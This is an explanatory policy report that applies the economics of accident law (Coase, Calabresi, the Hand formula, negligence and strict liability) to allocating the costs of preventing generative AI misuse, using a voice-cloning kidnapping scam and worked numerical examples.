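# Who Should Bear the Cost of Preventing Generative AI Misuse: Developers, Deployers or the Public

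## Who takes part in generative AI misuse, and what counts as a precaution cost

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Misuse means deliberately using a properly working system to harm or wrong someone, for instance by defrauding people, harassing them or attacking their computers. Several parties could make a given misuse less likely, and each would have to spend or give up something to do it. Lawyers and economists have long studied the same problem for car crashes and faulty goods in the economics of accident law, which deals with who should take care and who should pay when care fails. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, out of nearly $21 billion lost to cyber-enabled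 crime of all kinds.

One such fraud began at 10:22 a.m. on 14 May 2026, when a man telephoned Deborah Del Mastro in Martinez, California, and said he had her daughter. Del Mastro (2026) told a United States Senate committee in *The Worst Day of My Life* that she then heard a voice she recognised as her daughter's, crying and apologising, and that the man demanded $20,000. His demands went on for five and a half hours. She sent $2,000 from a money-transfer counter in a Walmart and $500 from a Walgreens, and her husband sent $1,700 and then $1,200, which was all they had left. She finally rang her daughter, who was at work. *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026) reported that the callers had used AI to mimic the voice. Neither account names a tool, and Del Mastro does not mention AI, so the cloning is an inference, though a reasonable one.

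The caller is the misuser, the person who uses an AI system for a harmful purpose. If he did clone the voice, he used a model from a developer, the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it. He probably also relied on a deployer, which offers a model to users in a product or service. The developer and deployer can be the same company, and either might have hindered him. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025, found that four of the six companies it examined took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning, and recommended a technical check that the speaker has consented to the cloning.

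The next group is the platforms, the services on which people share AI output or act on it, and the usual example is a social network. In the Martinez case, the telephone network carried the voice and the money-transfer companies paid out the cash. A social network may also have played a part, since fraudsters often take voice samples from social media, and a fraud specialist told Quigley that a few seconds of speech are enough.

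Del Mastro could, in principle, have protected herself too. *Testimony of Paul Benda* (Benda, 2026), given for the American Bankers Association at the same hearing, advises families to agree on a password in advance and to hang up and call back on a number they know. Agreeing on a password takes a minute, but it is harder to hang up on a man who says he will sell your daughter, and the caller had built his script around keeping Del Mastro on the line.

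Public bodies make up the rest of the chain. The police investigate, regulators can set rules for telephone companies, and legislators can impose new duties. Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* (2026) reports that Senator Hassan has asked voice-cloning companies whether they do more than take a customer's word about consent, and that Congress is considering a bill against digital impersonation fraud.

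The chain can include more parties. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists seven stages at which lawmakers could intervene, from chip makers, cloud providers and data suppliers to end users. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), written for the Consumer Federation of America, describes a "scam stack" that includes data brokers, caller-ID spoofers, advertising systems, payment firms and banks. Benda puts more weight on telephone companies and social networks, and he asks Congress to protect firms from liability when they share fraud warnings and delay suspicious payments in good faith. Neither witness is neutral, because Benda represents banks and Winters's organisation is suing Meta over scam advertisements. But they agree that no party can stop these frauds alone.

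### Misuse, malfunction and honest error

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, treats malicious use and malfunction as separate categories of risk. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes malicious use as intentionally using AI to cause harm, and malfunction as a system failing or operating outside its intended parameters. A user's honest error fits neither category. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives examples. A version of ChatGPT malfunctioned by falsely stating that Lemley was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. It also malfunctioned when it invented court cases that a lawyer then cited, though the lawyer made an error by not checking them. Someone who has a model write propaganda or malware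 is misusing it, even if the model is working as intended.

The same damage can happen in more than one of these ways. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a computer worm that spreads to computers worldwide. In one version, a company's researchers have a model write the worm during a test, and it escapes. In another, a criminal uses a released model to write it. Better laboratory containment would prevent the escape but would not stop the criminal.

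The most important consideration in choosing precautions is that misusers, unlike defects, adapt to them. Once engineers reduce how often a model invents accusations, the rate stays down until they change the model, but a fraudster who meets an obstacle looks for a way around it. For years people learned to spot scams by their bad grammar, and both Benda and Winters report that AI-written messages have made that clue much less useful. Benda also reports that in July 2026 the FBI warned about criminals posing as staff of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, where it asks fraud victims to report. The criminals used AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials to rob people who had already lost money. The usefulness of a precaution against misuse therefore depends on how well it works after misusers adapt, and a test on the day it is introduced will tend to overstate this.

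Misuse also puts a wrongdoer between the company and the victim. Most people would say that the wrongdoer should pay, and the law holds him liable, but he can be hard to find. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* quotes the expert review's statement that many tools for making deepfakes cost little or nothing, need no technical skill and allow anonymous use. This difficulty is largely why people ask who else should pay.

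### Closed and open-weight release

How much a developer can do about misuse depends on how much control it keeps over the model. A closed model runs on computers that the developer or deployer controls, so the company can refuse or log requests, close accounts, and fix a weakness for every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (training it further) or jailbreaking (wording requests to get past them). Jailbreaking also works on closed models, but the company can watch for it and respond. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the expert review found misuse of open-weight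 models harder to prevent and trace.

Open release also reduces the number of parties who can prevent misuse. If the Martinez caller ran a downloaded voice model on his own machine, no separate deployer could have asked him for proof of consent, and the developer had no chance to act after it published the parameters.

### Who acts, who pays and who bears the loss

People who argue over who should "bear the cost" of misuse often mean different things. They may mean who takes a precaution, who pays for it, or who suffers the harm it fails to prevent. Suppose a voice-cloning service takes the precaution of adding a consent check. Its customers pay for much of it through higher subscription fees, and they also spend time proving consent. The remaining harm falls on people who are deceived by phone calls in cloned voices and have never heard of the service.

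Precaution cost covers everything that anyone gives up to make harm less likely, and much of it never appears in a company's accounts. Consumer Reports notes that voice cloning has ordinary uses in audio editing and narration, so a check that turns away an honest narrator has a cost even if the software was free. Curl and Rozenshtein worry that models will become overly cautious and refuse sensitive topics, which would make them worse tools for teaching and research. Victims bear precaution costs too. Del Mastro told Quigley that her family now shares locations by phone, which means giving up some privacy. She also advises people not to answer unknown numbers, and anyone who follows that advice will eventually miss an important call.

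A liability rule determines when one party must compensate another, and therefore who bears the harm that precautions fail to prevent. A court either orders someone to pay or leaves the loss with the victim. A regulation could require a company to install a consent check, but a liability rule influences precautions only indirectly. A company that expects to pay for frauds has a reason to prevent them, and it will try to recover what it spends through its prices. How much it recovers depends on whether customers can go elsewhere.

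"The public" can mean potential victims or taxpayers. Potential victims include nearly everyone with a telephone, and they have to stay vigilant and risk having their savings stolen. Taxpayers pay for the Martinez police investigation and would pay for the federal anti-fraud office and the grants to state crime centres that Benda proposes. Moving a cost from one group to the other changes who pays, even though both are called "the public". A retired couple who lose $5,400 bear the whole loss themselves, whereas a tax spreads the same sum across so many people that each person pays very little.

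### Forms of liability

Negligence is the default rule in American tort law, the law of civil wrongs. A party is negligent if it takes less precaution than a court requires, a level known as due care, and it must then pay for the harm that results. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts set that level by looking to safety statutes and industry standards. Industry standards may not help a victim of voice cloning much, because if four in six services skip the basic steps, skipping them is the standard, though a court can still find a whole industry careless. Courts also tend to treat a third party's wrongdoing as an "intervening cause" that frees the defendant from liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have warned of misuse so publicly that they would struggle to call it unforeseeable, but some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable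 misuse. The victim must also trace the harm to a particular defendant, which Del Mastro could not do because no tool was identified. If a victim could trace the harm to several defendants, the court would need another rule, such as joint and several liability, to divide the loss.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took all due care. American courts apply the rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably join the list. They also note that courts are reluctant to add to it and usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its possession. The second point seems to count against strict liability for open-weight developers, whose models leave their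 possession by design.

Product liability concerns defects. In the usual American scheme, a product is defective if it departs from its maker's own design, if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the danger, or if it lacks adequate instructions or warnings. A cloning service without a consent check would raise the question of whether its design was defective. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mixture of strict liability and rules that work much like negligence, in a balance that varies from state to state, although people often call it strict. They also found, in May 2024, that American courts mostly did not count software as a product unless it came inside a physical one.

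### The economic aim

Economists judge these rules by the sum of the harm that occurs, the cost of precautions and the cost of running the legal system. The best rule makes this total smallest, usually by putting pressure on the least-cost avoider, the party that can reduce the total most cheaply. Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, applied this approach to generative AI, asking first whether the market fails at all and then how regulation, negligence and strict liability would change the incentives of injurers and victims. Fraud transfers money rather than destroying it, so a strict accounting of social welfare might not count the Del Mastros' $5,400 as a loss. This report follows the usual practice of giving the criminal's gain no weight.

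Suppose a voice-cloning service has 100,000 subscribers, and each year fraudsters use it for 100 fake kidnappings that cost the victims $5,000 each, or $500,000 in total. A consent check would prevent 60 of them. Each year, it would cost the service $150,000 to run and cost honest customers $50,000 in time and abandoned projects. The check is worth having because it would reduce harm to $200,000 and add $200,000 in precaution costs, lowering the total from $500,000 to $400,000. Suppose also, for now, that every victim can identify and sue the service, that lawsuits cost nothing, and that a court would regard the check as due care.

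| Rule | Does the service install the check? | Service pays | Customers give up | Victims bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | $0 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Negligence | Yes | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Strict liability | Yes | $350,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $400,000 |

Without liability, the service would save nothing by spending $150,000 on the check, so it leaves the check out. Under negligence, it avoids $500,000 in damages by adding the check. Under strict liability, the check reduces damages from $500,000 to $200,000, which also justifies the expense. If the service passes all its costs on, each subscriber pays $1.50 a year more under negligence and $3.50 more under strict liability.

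The assumptions that lawsuits are free and that every victim can identify the service matter a good deal. Under strict liability, the 40 remaining victims all have claims. If each claim costs $2,000 to process, the total rises to $480,000; at $3,000 it reaches $520,000, which is more than the total with no check and no lawsuits. Negligence should produce fewer claims, but each is likely to cost more because the court has to decide how careful the service was. Identifying the service is the bigger problem. If only one victim in ten can show which service the fraudster used, the service expects to pay $50,000 in damages without the check. The check alone costs three times that, so the service leaves it out under either rule.

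When the rules work, negligence and strict liability lead to the same precaution and, legal costs aside, the same total cost. They differ in who bears the remaining $200,000 of harm, which falls on 40 families under negligence and on 100,000 subscribers under strict liability. Comparing total costs can't settle which group should bear it, so that choice depends on fairness.

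## The least-cost avoider

### From Coase to Calabresi

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that stopping one party from harming another also harms the first. Economists before him had tended to assume that whoever causes harm should pay for it. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door. Restricting the machinery would mean better medical care and fewer sweets, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of each.

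Coase then asked whether it matters whom the law makes liable. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it costs him $3 in lost income. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. When bargaining is free, liability affects who is richer but not the size of the herd.

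Coase went on to say that bargaining is rarely free. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If that costs too much, the existing legal rule stands, so Coase wanted courts to consider the economic consequences of their decisions. AI misuse is an extreme case. Deborah Del Mastro could not have bargained in advance with the man who phoned her, or with a voice-cloning company she had no reason to know about.

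Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, built a theory of accident law on similar ideas. *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (Posner, 2005) reports that Calabresi had not seen Coase's article when he wrote his own first article on the subject. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi took it as "axiomatic" that the main aim of accident law is to reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and of avoiding them. On this view, legal responsibility should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", or least-cost avoider.

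If party *i* alone took precautions, the total cost would be what it spends, *c*<sub>i</sub>, plus the harm that still occurs, *h*<sub>i</sub>. The least-cost avoider is the party with the lowest total, provided that the total is lower than the harm with no precautions. This may not be the party with the cheapest precaution. If frauds cost $10 million a year, a $10,000 warning notice that stops 1% of them leaves a total of $9.91 million, while a $1 million check that stops half leaves $6 million.

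The least-cost avoider can be the injurer, the victim or a third party (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) uses a stricter definition, under which several parties could take care but only one should, because a second party's care would be wasted. For example, if a diver and a swimmer are about to collide, only one of them needs to change direction. Generative AI misuse seldom fits this stricter definition neatly.

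### Wealth, insurance, timing and blame

The least-cost avoider is the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. People often confuse it with the richest party, the best insurer, the last party to act or the most blameworthy one, but none of these traits settles who it is. In the Martinez case, those four were probably all different. Walmart, where Del Mastro sent the first payment, probably had the most money. A bank or an insurance company could have spread the loss most easily. Del Mastro and the clerks at the money-transfer counters had the last chance to stop the payments, and the caller was the most to blame.

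Calabresi treated insuring against accidents separately from avoiding them. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he distinguished the costs of accidents and their prevention from the costs of spreading losses and of running the legal system. The best avoider and the best insurer can be the same party. In 2003, a court in Venice held Italy's education ministry liable after a girl fell against a glass wall in a school gym. The judge reasoned that the party in the best position to control the risk should pay, and that it could also insure or spread the cost among users. With AI, the best avoider and the best insurer may well be different parties. A small voice-cloning company might be able to add a consent check cheaply, yet go bankrupt after a few large claims.

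The last party to act can also be a poor choice. An old doctrine called "last clear chance" puts the loss on whoever could have prevented the accident last. That would be Del Mastro or a clerk, whose chance to check came when checking was hardest.

### Malicious users

People who argue that manufacturers should generally be liable for misuse often begin with examples of honest mistakes. In a well-known story, pilots kept retracting their landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. Putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem without requiring every pilot to be constantly careful.

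Supporters of manufacturer liability extend this reasoning to deliberate misuse. They argue that if enough people use a product, some will abuse it despite the legal penalties, so only the manufacturer can reduce the total harm. They add that a manufacturer held liable can still sell a product that does more good than harm, because it can raise its prices to cover the damages.

The main objection is that malice reverses which party can prevent harm more easily. Avoiding mistakes takes users constant attention, whereas refraining from fraud takes no effort. Designing a product that defeats fraudsters is also much harder than designing one that prevents mistakes, because fraudsters adapt. By the definition above, the misuser is always the least-cost avoider, since he could prevent all the harm without spending anything.

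The objection gets the ranking right, but the ranking is useful only if liability can make the least-cost avoider act. Suppose a fraudster takes $5,000 from each victim, and a court makes him repay it in one case in a hundred. He expects to lose $50 per fraud, so he carries on. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain more generally that injurers take too little care when they expect to pay for only a fraction of the harm, for instance because they are anonymous or have little money. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the least-cost avoider principle may point to the end user in cases of intentional misuse, but note that ordinary legal enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the court's reach, which a misuser often isn't.

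The next step is therefore to find the cheapest avoider among those who respond to liability, though the misuser still owes the full amount if caught. That avoider may not be the manufacturer. Keeping an heirloom in a vault is cheaper than designing a backpack that can't carry stolen goods, so the owner is usually a better choice than the backpack's manufacturer. But a company running a closed AI model can see what each user asks for, even if it often can't tell why. This makes it better placed than most manufacturers to prevent misuse, though how much better depends on the misuse.

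Supporters of manufacturer liability also cite workers' compensation, which made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. They say it made factories much safer. Calabresi made the same claim, but Posner complains that he cited no data. Later research left it unclear whether the change systematically reduced accidents, and the change may have increased injuries by making workers less careful. Workers' compensation is therefore weak evidence for making AI companies pay for misuse, especially since injured workers, unlike people who misuse AI, were not trying to defeat the safety measures.

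### The argument about securities violations

The FAIRR Act, a US Senate bill, proposed to make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers take reasonable steps to prevent it. Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, opposed the bill in a 2024 article in The Regulatory Review, *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, arguing that AI providers are probably not the least-cost avoiders of such violations. Some of his premises are much stronger than others.

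He starts with registered firms, such as brokers and investment advisers. They have compliance teams and know what they are using the AI for, so they can usually prevent violations more cheaply than the developer of a general-purpose model. This argument is convincing. Registered firms are also easy to find and sue, so they respond to liability. However, a compliance team is less useful if the managers are committing the fraud.

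Solowey says that, for individuals, legal advice about one known activity usually costs less than a compliance program that covers every possible violation. But this compares one user's bill with the cost of a program that would serve every user. If 100,000 users each needed $300 of advice, they would spend $30 million in total, which would pay for a good deal of compliance work. Legal advice also helps only people who want to obey the law, and wouldn't stop someone who knowingly breaks it by using AI to write false rumours about a company before selling its shares.

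Solowey also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that full liability for all their outputs would probably bankrupt AI providers. This could be a loss to society, because a provider captures only part of the benefit of its product and might fail even if the product did more good than harm. But the bill has an exception for reasonable precautions, so Cowen's objection applies to a stricter rule. Solowey replies in effect that Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, interpreted the bill as imposing strict liability. Even on that reading, the objection is about how much providers would pay and doesn't show that someone else could prevent violations more cheaply.

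Another worry is that plaintiffs and regulators would pursue rich AI companies and let the actual violators off. Solowey is right that wealth is a bad reason to choose a defendant. A party that can't pay damages has little reason to fear them, but wealth beyond that point doesn't make a company better at preventing fraud. He concedes that having one obvious defendant could make the legal system cheaper to run. Following the law professor Richard Epstein, he rightly asks whether worse incentives would cancel out the savings, but he gives no figures that would answer the question.

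Solowey's last economic premise is that state-of-mind requirements partly reflect whether a defendant was in a position to avoid the harm. Private securities fraud claims generally require an intent to deceive, and the bill would treat the provider as having the required state of mind. The premise works for foreseeability, which is part of negligence, because nobody can guard against something they couldn't foresee. It works less well for intent, since a company with no wish to deceive anyone might still be able to stop a fraud cheaply.

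Solowey also points out that in most of the United States, product liability covers physical harm to people and property but not purely economic losses. This is a serious obstacle for fraud victims, whose main loss is usually money, though it doesn't determine who the least-cost avoider is.

His argument is good for registered firms and reasonable for honest individuals who know they need advice. It is weak for deliberate fraud, because it compares the AI provider with a user whom liability may not deter. It would be more useful to compare the provider with brokers and exchanges, which handle the trades and might notice suspicious ones. They might be able to prevent fraud at lower cost than AI providers, in which case his conclusion would be right for a different reason.

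### A worked example

Suppose voice-clone scams cost a million households $10 million a year (all figures here are invented) and nobody can find the scammers. The developer of the voice model could add a consent check. A separate deployer, which sells access to the model, could vet its account holders. Households could make a habit of hanging up and calling back, which would cost each of them $2 a year in time and trouble.

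| Who acts alone | Precaution cost | Share of harm stopped | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 0% | $10m | $10m |
| Developer | $1m | 50% | $5m | $6m |
| Deployer | $1.5m | 40% | $6m | $7.5m |
| Households | $2m | 30% | $7m | $9m |

Any of these precautions is better than none, and the developer is the least-cost avoider. The deployer would be the least-cost avoider only if the developer's consent check cost more than $2.5 million or stopped less than 35% of the harm.

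The households would benefit from paying for the check themselves, since it would cost each $1 and save each $5 on average. This is the kind of bargain Coase had in mind, but someone would have to organise a million households, and each would be better off letting the others pay. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) counts the cost of excluding such freeloaders as one of the costs of negotiating. Because the bargain is impractical, it matters whom the law makes liable.

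### Uncertainty about the least-cost avoider

The least-cost avoider varies with the type of misuse. A developer can check whether a speaker has consented to voice cloning, but a phishing email can look much like honest marketing, so a developer that blocked phishing emails would often block legitimate ones too. An email service or a bank may have more context. Child sexual abuse material is harmful in any context, and Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that joint and several liability across the whole production chain may be appropriate for it. They also think reasonable people will often disagree about who the least-cost avoider is.

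Courts may not know what each precaution costs, and the parties may not know each other's costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that this can lead everyone to take too little care. In the example, suppose a court will put the whole loss on whichever party it considers the least-cost avoider. Everyone thinks there is a 15% chance it will choose the developer, a 30% chance it will choose the deployer and a 55% chance it will leave the loss with the households. The consent check would prevent $5 million of harm, but the developer expects to save only 15% of that, or $750,000, which is less than the check costs. The deployer would spend $1.5 million to save an expected $1.2 million, and the households would spend $2 million to save an expected $1.65 million. As a result, nobody takes precautions, and the scams cause the full $10 million of harm.

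Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this problem "the tragedy of common safety". They find that fines can solve it, because a regulator can fine a party for failing to take a precaution whether or not any harm follows. They admit that they assume an ideal regulator and ignore problems such as industry influence.

Calabresi and Melamed suggest that when a court doesn't know who the least-cost avoider is, it should put the loss on the party that can most easily get that avoider to act. Suppose the court wrongly makes the deployer liable for all the harm. The deployer could vet accounts, for a total cost of $7.5 million, or pay the developer $1 million to add the consent check, for a total of $6 million. The two companies already do business together, so they could probably agree on the check. If the court wrongly leaves the loss with the households, a million people would have to organise to make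 such a deal. This is a good reason to make one of the companies liable in doubtful cases. The reason is weaker for open-weight models, because the deployer may have no contract with the developer.

Choosing the right party may not be enough. The consent check leaves $5 million of harm, and account vetting or calling back might stop some of the scams it misses. Whether those precautions are worth adding depends on how much they overlap with the check.

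## When several parties should take care at once

Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that looking for a single least-cost avoider assumes that one party's precaution would prevent the harm by itself. A consent check that stops only half of all voice-clone scams doesn't meet that assumption. Economists call precaution bilateral when an injurer and a victim can both reduce a risk, and multilateral when more parties can.

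### The model

The first formal economic model of accident law came from Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, and it had one injurer and one victim. Adding a third party is easy. For AI misuse, let *x* be what the developer spends on care, *y* what the deployer spends and *z* what potential victims spend, counting time and trouble as money. The probability that misuse causes harm is *p*(*x*, *y*, *z*), which depends on all three amounts, and *L* is the loss if it does. Multiplying *p* by *L* gives the expected harm, so a 1% chance of losing $5,000 counts as $50. The aim is to choose *x*, *y* and *z* to minimise

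*x* + *y* + *z* + *p*(*x*, *y*, *z*)*L*

More spending by anyone lowers *p*, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. At the minimum, the last dollar that each party spends prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. For the developer, this condition is

−(∂*p*/∂*x*)*L* = 1

where ∂*p*/∂*x* is the change in the probability when the developer spends slightly more and nobody else changes what they do. The minus sign is there because the change is a fall. The same condition holds for *y* and *z*. A party whose first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm should spend nothing.

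This sum has no separate term for the misuser, whose reactions are included only in *p*. This is the model's weakest part when applied to AI misuse, because *p* will gradually rise again as fraudsters learn to get around a precaution.

### The Hand formula

A judge had reached much the same idea decades earlier. On 4 January 1944, the barge Anna C. broke loose from a Manhattan pier, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Two men working from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines badly. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time for the tugs to keep the barge afloat.

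Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if *B* is less than *P* times *L*. On this reasoning the court divided the sinking damages equally among the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug.

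Hand's formula, as he stated it, compares the burden of a precaution with the whole expected loss, which is right only if the precaution would prevent all of it. Suppose scams cost $10 million a year and a $1.5 million precaution would stop a tenth of them. The burden is well below $10 million, but the precaution prevents only $1 million in losses, so it wastes $500,000. Economists therefore apply the formula at the margin, so care is due when its burden is less than the expected harm it prevents. If courts set due care this way, the legal standard matches the minimum in the model.

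The burden of a precaution should also include what it costs other people. Perry (2024) argues that the usual formula counts only the cost to the potential injurer. Imagine a filter that costs a voice-cloning company $200,000 a year, prevents $600,000 of fraud and blocks honest narration worth $1 million. The filter passes the usual formula, but society would be $600,000 better off without it.

### Substitutes and complements

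Two precautions are substitutes if taking one makes the other less useful, and complements if taking one makes the other more useful. A consent check and a household's habit of calling back are substitutes, because the household doesn't need to catch the scams that the check stops. A developer can embed an inaudible marker in cloned speech, and a telephone company can scan calls for it. These precautions are complements, because neither is useful without the other.

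The least-cost avoider is hard to identify when precautions are complements. If the marker and the scanner cost $500,000 each and together prevent $3 million of fraud, both are worth having. But each prevents nothing without the other, so neither company looks like an avoider when considered alone.

### Completing the example

The voice-clone example started with $10 million of harm and three possible precautions: the developer's consent check, the deployer's account vetting and call-backs by households. Suppose their effects are independent, so each stops a fixed share of the scams the others miss. The consent check halves the harm to $5 million, and vetting then cuts that by 40%, to $3 million.

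| Who acts | Precaution cost | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | $1m | $5m | $6m |
| Developer and deployer | $2.5m | $3m | $5.5m |
| Developer and households | $3m | $3.5m | $6.5m |
| Deployer and households | $3.5m | $4.2m | $7.7m |
| All three | $4.5m | $2.1m | $6.6m |

The cheapest arrangement is for both the developer and the deployer to take precautions. Having households call back costs $2 million and stops 30% of the remaining scams, so it pays for itself only when more than about $6.7 million of harm remains. Either company's precaution alone brings the harm below that, so households should call back only if neither company acts.

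This result depends on the assumption that the two precautions work independently. Vetting is worth its $1.5 million cost only if it stops at least 30% of the scams that get past the consent check. Adding it raises the total from $6 million to $7.5 million if it catches only people the check would have caught anyway, and lowers the total to $3.5 million if the two precautions catch entirely different people. Some overlap seems likely with deliberate misuse, since a fraudster skilled enough to fake consent can probably fake an identity too, so the 40% in the example may be too high.

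### Whose care a court should assume

If each party's best level of care depends on what the others do, a court applying the Hand formula has to make an assumption about the others' care. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, distinguish between judging each party in isolation, judging it given what the others actually did, and judging it given what the others should have done.

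In their example, an accident has a one in ten chance of causing a $1,000 loss, so the expected loss is $100. The injurer could prevent the accident entirely for $60, and the victim could halve the risk for $40. It is efficient for the injurer to spend $60 and the victim nothing. If neither does anything, a court that judges each party given the other's actual behaviour would find both negligent, because the victim's $40 would have saved $50. A court that assumes the other party behaved efficiently would blame only the injurer, because the victim would have faced no risk if the injurer had taken care. If the victim has already spent the $40, the first court would excuse the injurer, whose $60 would save only another $50, but the second would still find him negligent.

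The choice matters a great deal to fraud victims. In the voice-clone example, calling back costs a household $2 a year. If both companies have done their part, calling back prevents only 90 cents of expected harm, so the household would not be careless to skip it. If neither company has done anything, calling back prevents $3 of expected harm, and a court that looked at actual behaviour could hold the household negligent because the companies had failed to take care.

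Feldman and Kim argue that Hand himself looked at actual behaviour, since he found both sides negligent and thought that a barge owner should expect some careless work in a busy wartime harbour. This approach makes some sense, because people do receive these calls, whatever the companies ought to have done. But Feldman and Kim show that it can leave the parties in an inefficient equilibrium, meaning a bad outcome that no party can improve for itself by acting alone. It also fails for complements. The developer could excuse the missing marker because nobody scans for it, and the telephone company could excuse the missing scanner because there is no marker. Assuming efficient behaviour avoids both problems, but it requires the court to work out the best arrangement for everyone.

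### The rules compared

Suppose that the law still cannot reach the fraudsters, that every victim can identify and sue both companies at no cost, and that courts know all the figures and judge each party as if the others took due care. The liability rules then lead to the following results.

| Rule | Who acts | Remaining harm, and who bears it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Households | $7m, households | $9m |
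| Negligence for both companies | Developer and deployer | $3m, households | $5.5m |
| Strict developer liability | Developer | $5m, developer | $6m |
| The same, with a contract | Developer and deployer | $3m, developer | $5.5m |
| Strict liability split 50:50 | Developer | $5m, half each | $6m |

If the companies aren't liable, each household spends $2 on calling back to save itself $3, and the companies have no reason to do anything. A household can call back on its own, whereas a million households would have to organise to pay for the developer's check.

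Under negligence, the developer expects the deployer to vet accounts, so it compares $1 million for the check with $6 million in damages. The deployer compares $1.5 million for vetting with $5 million in damages, so both meet the standard. Households bear the remaining harm, so they correctly weigh the benefits of calling back and decide against it. This is Brown's main result, which Shavell sets out for the two-party case: if courts set due care at the efficient level, careful behaviour by everyone is an equilibrium, and nobody is found negligent.

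Strict liability for the developer alone gives the deployer no reason to act, so the total stays at $6 million unless the companies make a deal. Vetting would cost the deployer $1.5 million and save the developer $2 million in damages, so both would be better off if the developer paid the deployer any amount between those figures to do it.

Splitting strict liability equally would not get both companies to act here. Vetting would reduce the harm by $2 million, but the deployer would save only half of that, which is less than the $1.5 million vetting costs. No other split works either. The deployer needs to bear at least 75% of the harm before vetting pays, and the developer needs to bear at least a third before it will run the check alongside a deployer that vets, so the shares would have to total more than 100%. The companies could again fix this by contract, since under an equal split vetting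 saves the developer $1 million too. Without a contract, negligence works better because a company that fails to take due care faces the entire loss, not just a share of it. How courts divide a loss when several defendants fail to take due care is a separate matter.

### Careless victims

Under strict liability, a victim who expects full compensation has no financial reason to take precautions. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which the injurer pays only if the victim took due care. Shavell shows that this defence gives both sides the right incentives. The victim takes care to keep the right to compensation, and the injurer takes care because it must compensate a careful victim.

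The defence makes no difference in the original example, where households shouldn't call back anyway. It would matter if the scammers used an open-weight model and neither the check nor the vetting were possible. Under strict liability alone, households would then gain nothing by calling back, and the scams would cost $10 million. With the defence, households would call back and the total cost would fall to $9 million.

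The developer normally makes its choices long before the victim gets a call. Daughety and Reinganum (2013), in *Cumulative Harm, Products Liability, and Bilateral Care*, model this sequence for a firm and its customers, in cases where harm rises faster than consumption. They find that strict liability with the defence still leads both to take efficient care at any given level of output. They also note that customers who expect less than full compensation will take some care even without the defence, though probably too little. People seem even more likely to guard against fake kidnapping calls under any rule, because no refund would make up for five and a half hours of believing that a stranger has your daughter.

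### Mistakes about due care

Courts won't know the figures as precisely as the example assumes. To set due care for the deployer, a court has to estimate how many additional scams vetting would stop once the consent check is in place. Strict liability requires less information, since the court only has to observe the harm. A contributory-negligence defence removes much of that advantage, as Shavell notes, because the court must then work out due care for the victim.

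If a court asks too little and lets the developer skip the check, the deployer still vets accounts, but the total rises from $5.5 million to $7.5 million. A court can also ask too much, for example by demanding an elaborate check that stops no more fraud than the basic one. A developer that ran only the basic check would spend $1 million on it and pay $3 million in damages, so it would rather comply with any standard that costs less than $4 million. If the standard costs just under that, nearly $3 million is wasted. If it costs more, the developer runs the basic check and pays for the harm, so a standard that is far too high can waste less money than one that is only somewhat too high. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, observes that injurers facing such a high standard are in effect strictly liable.

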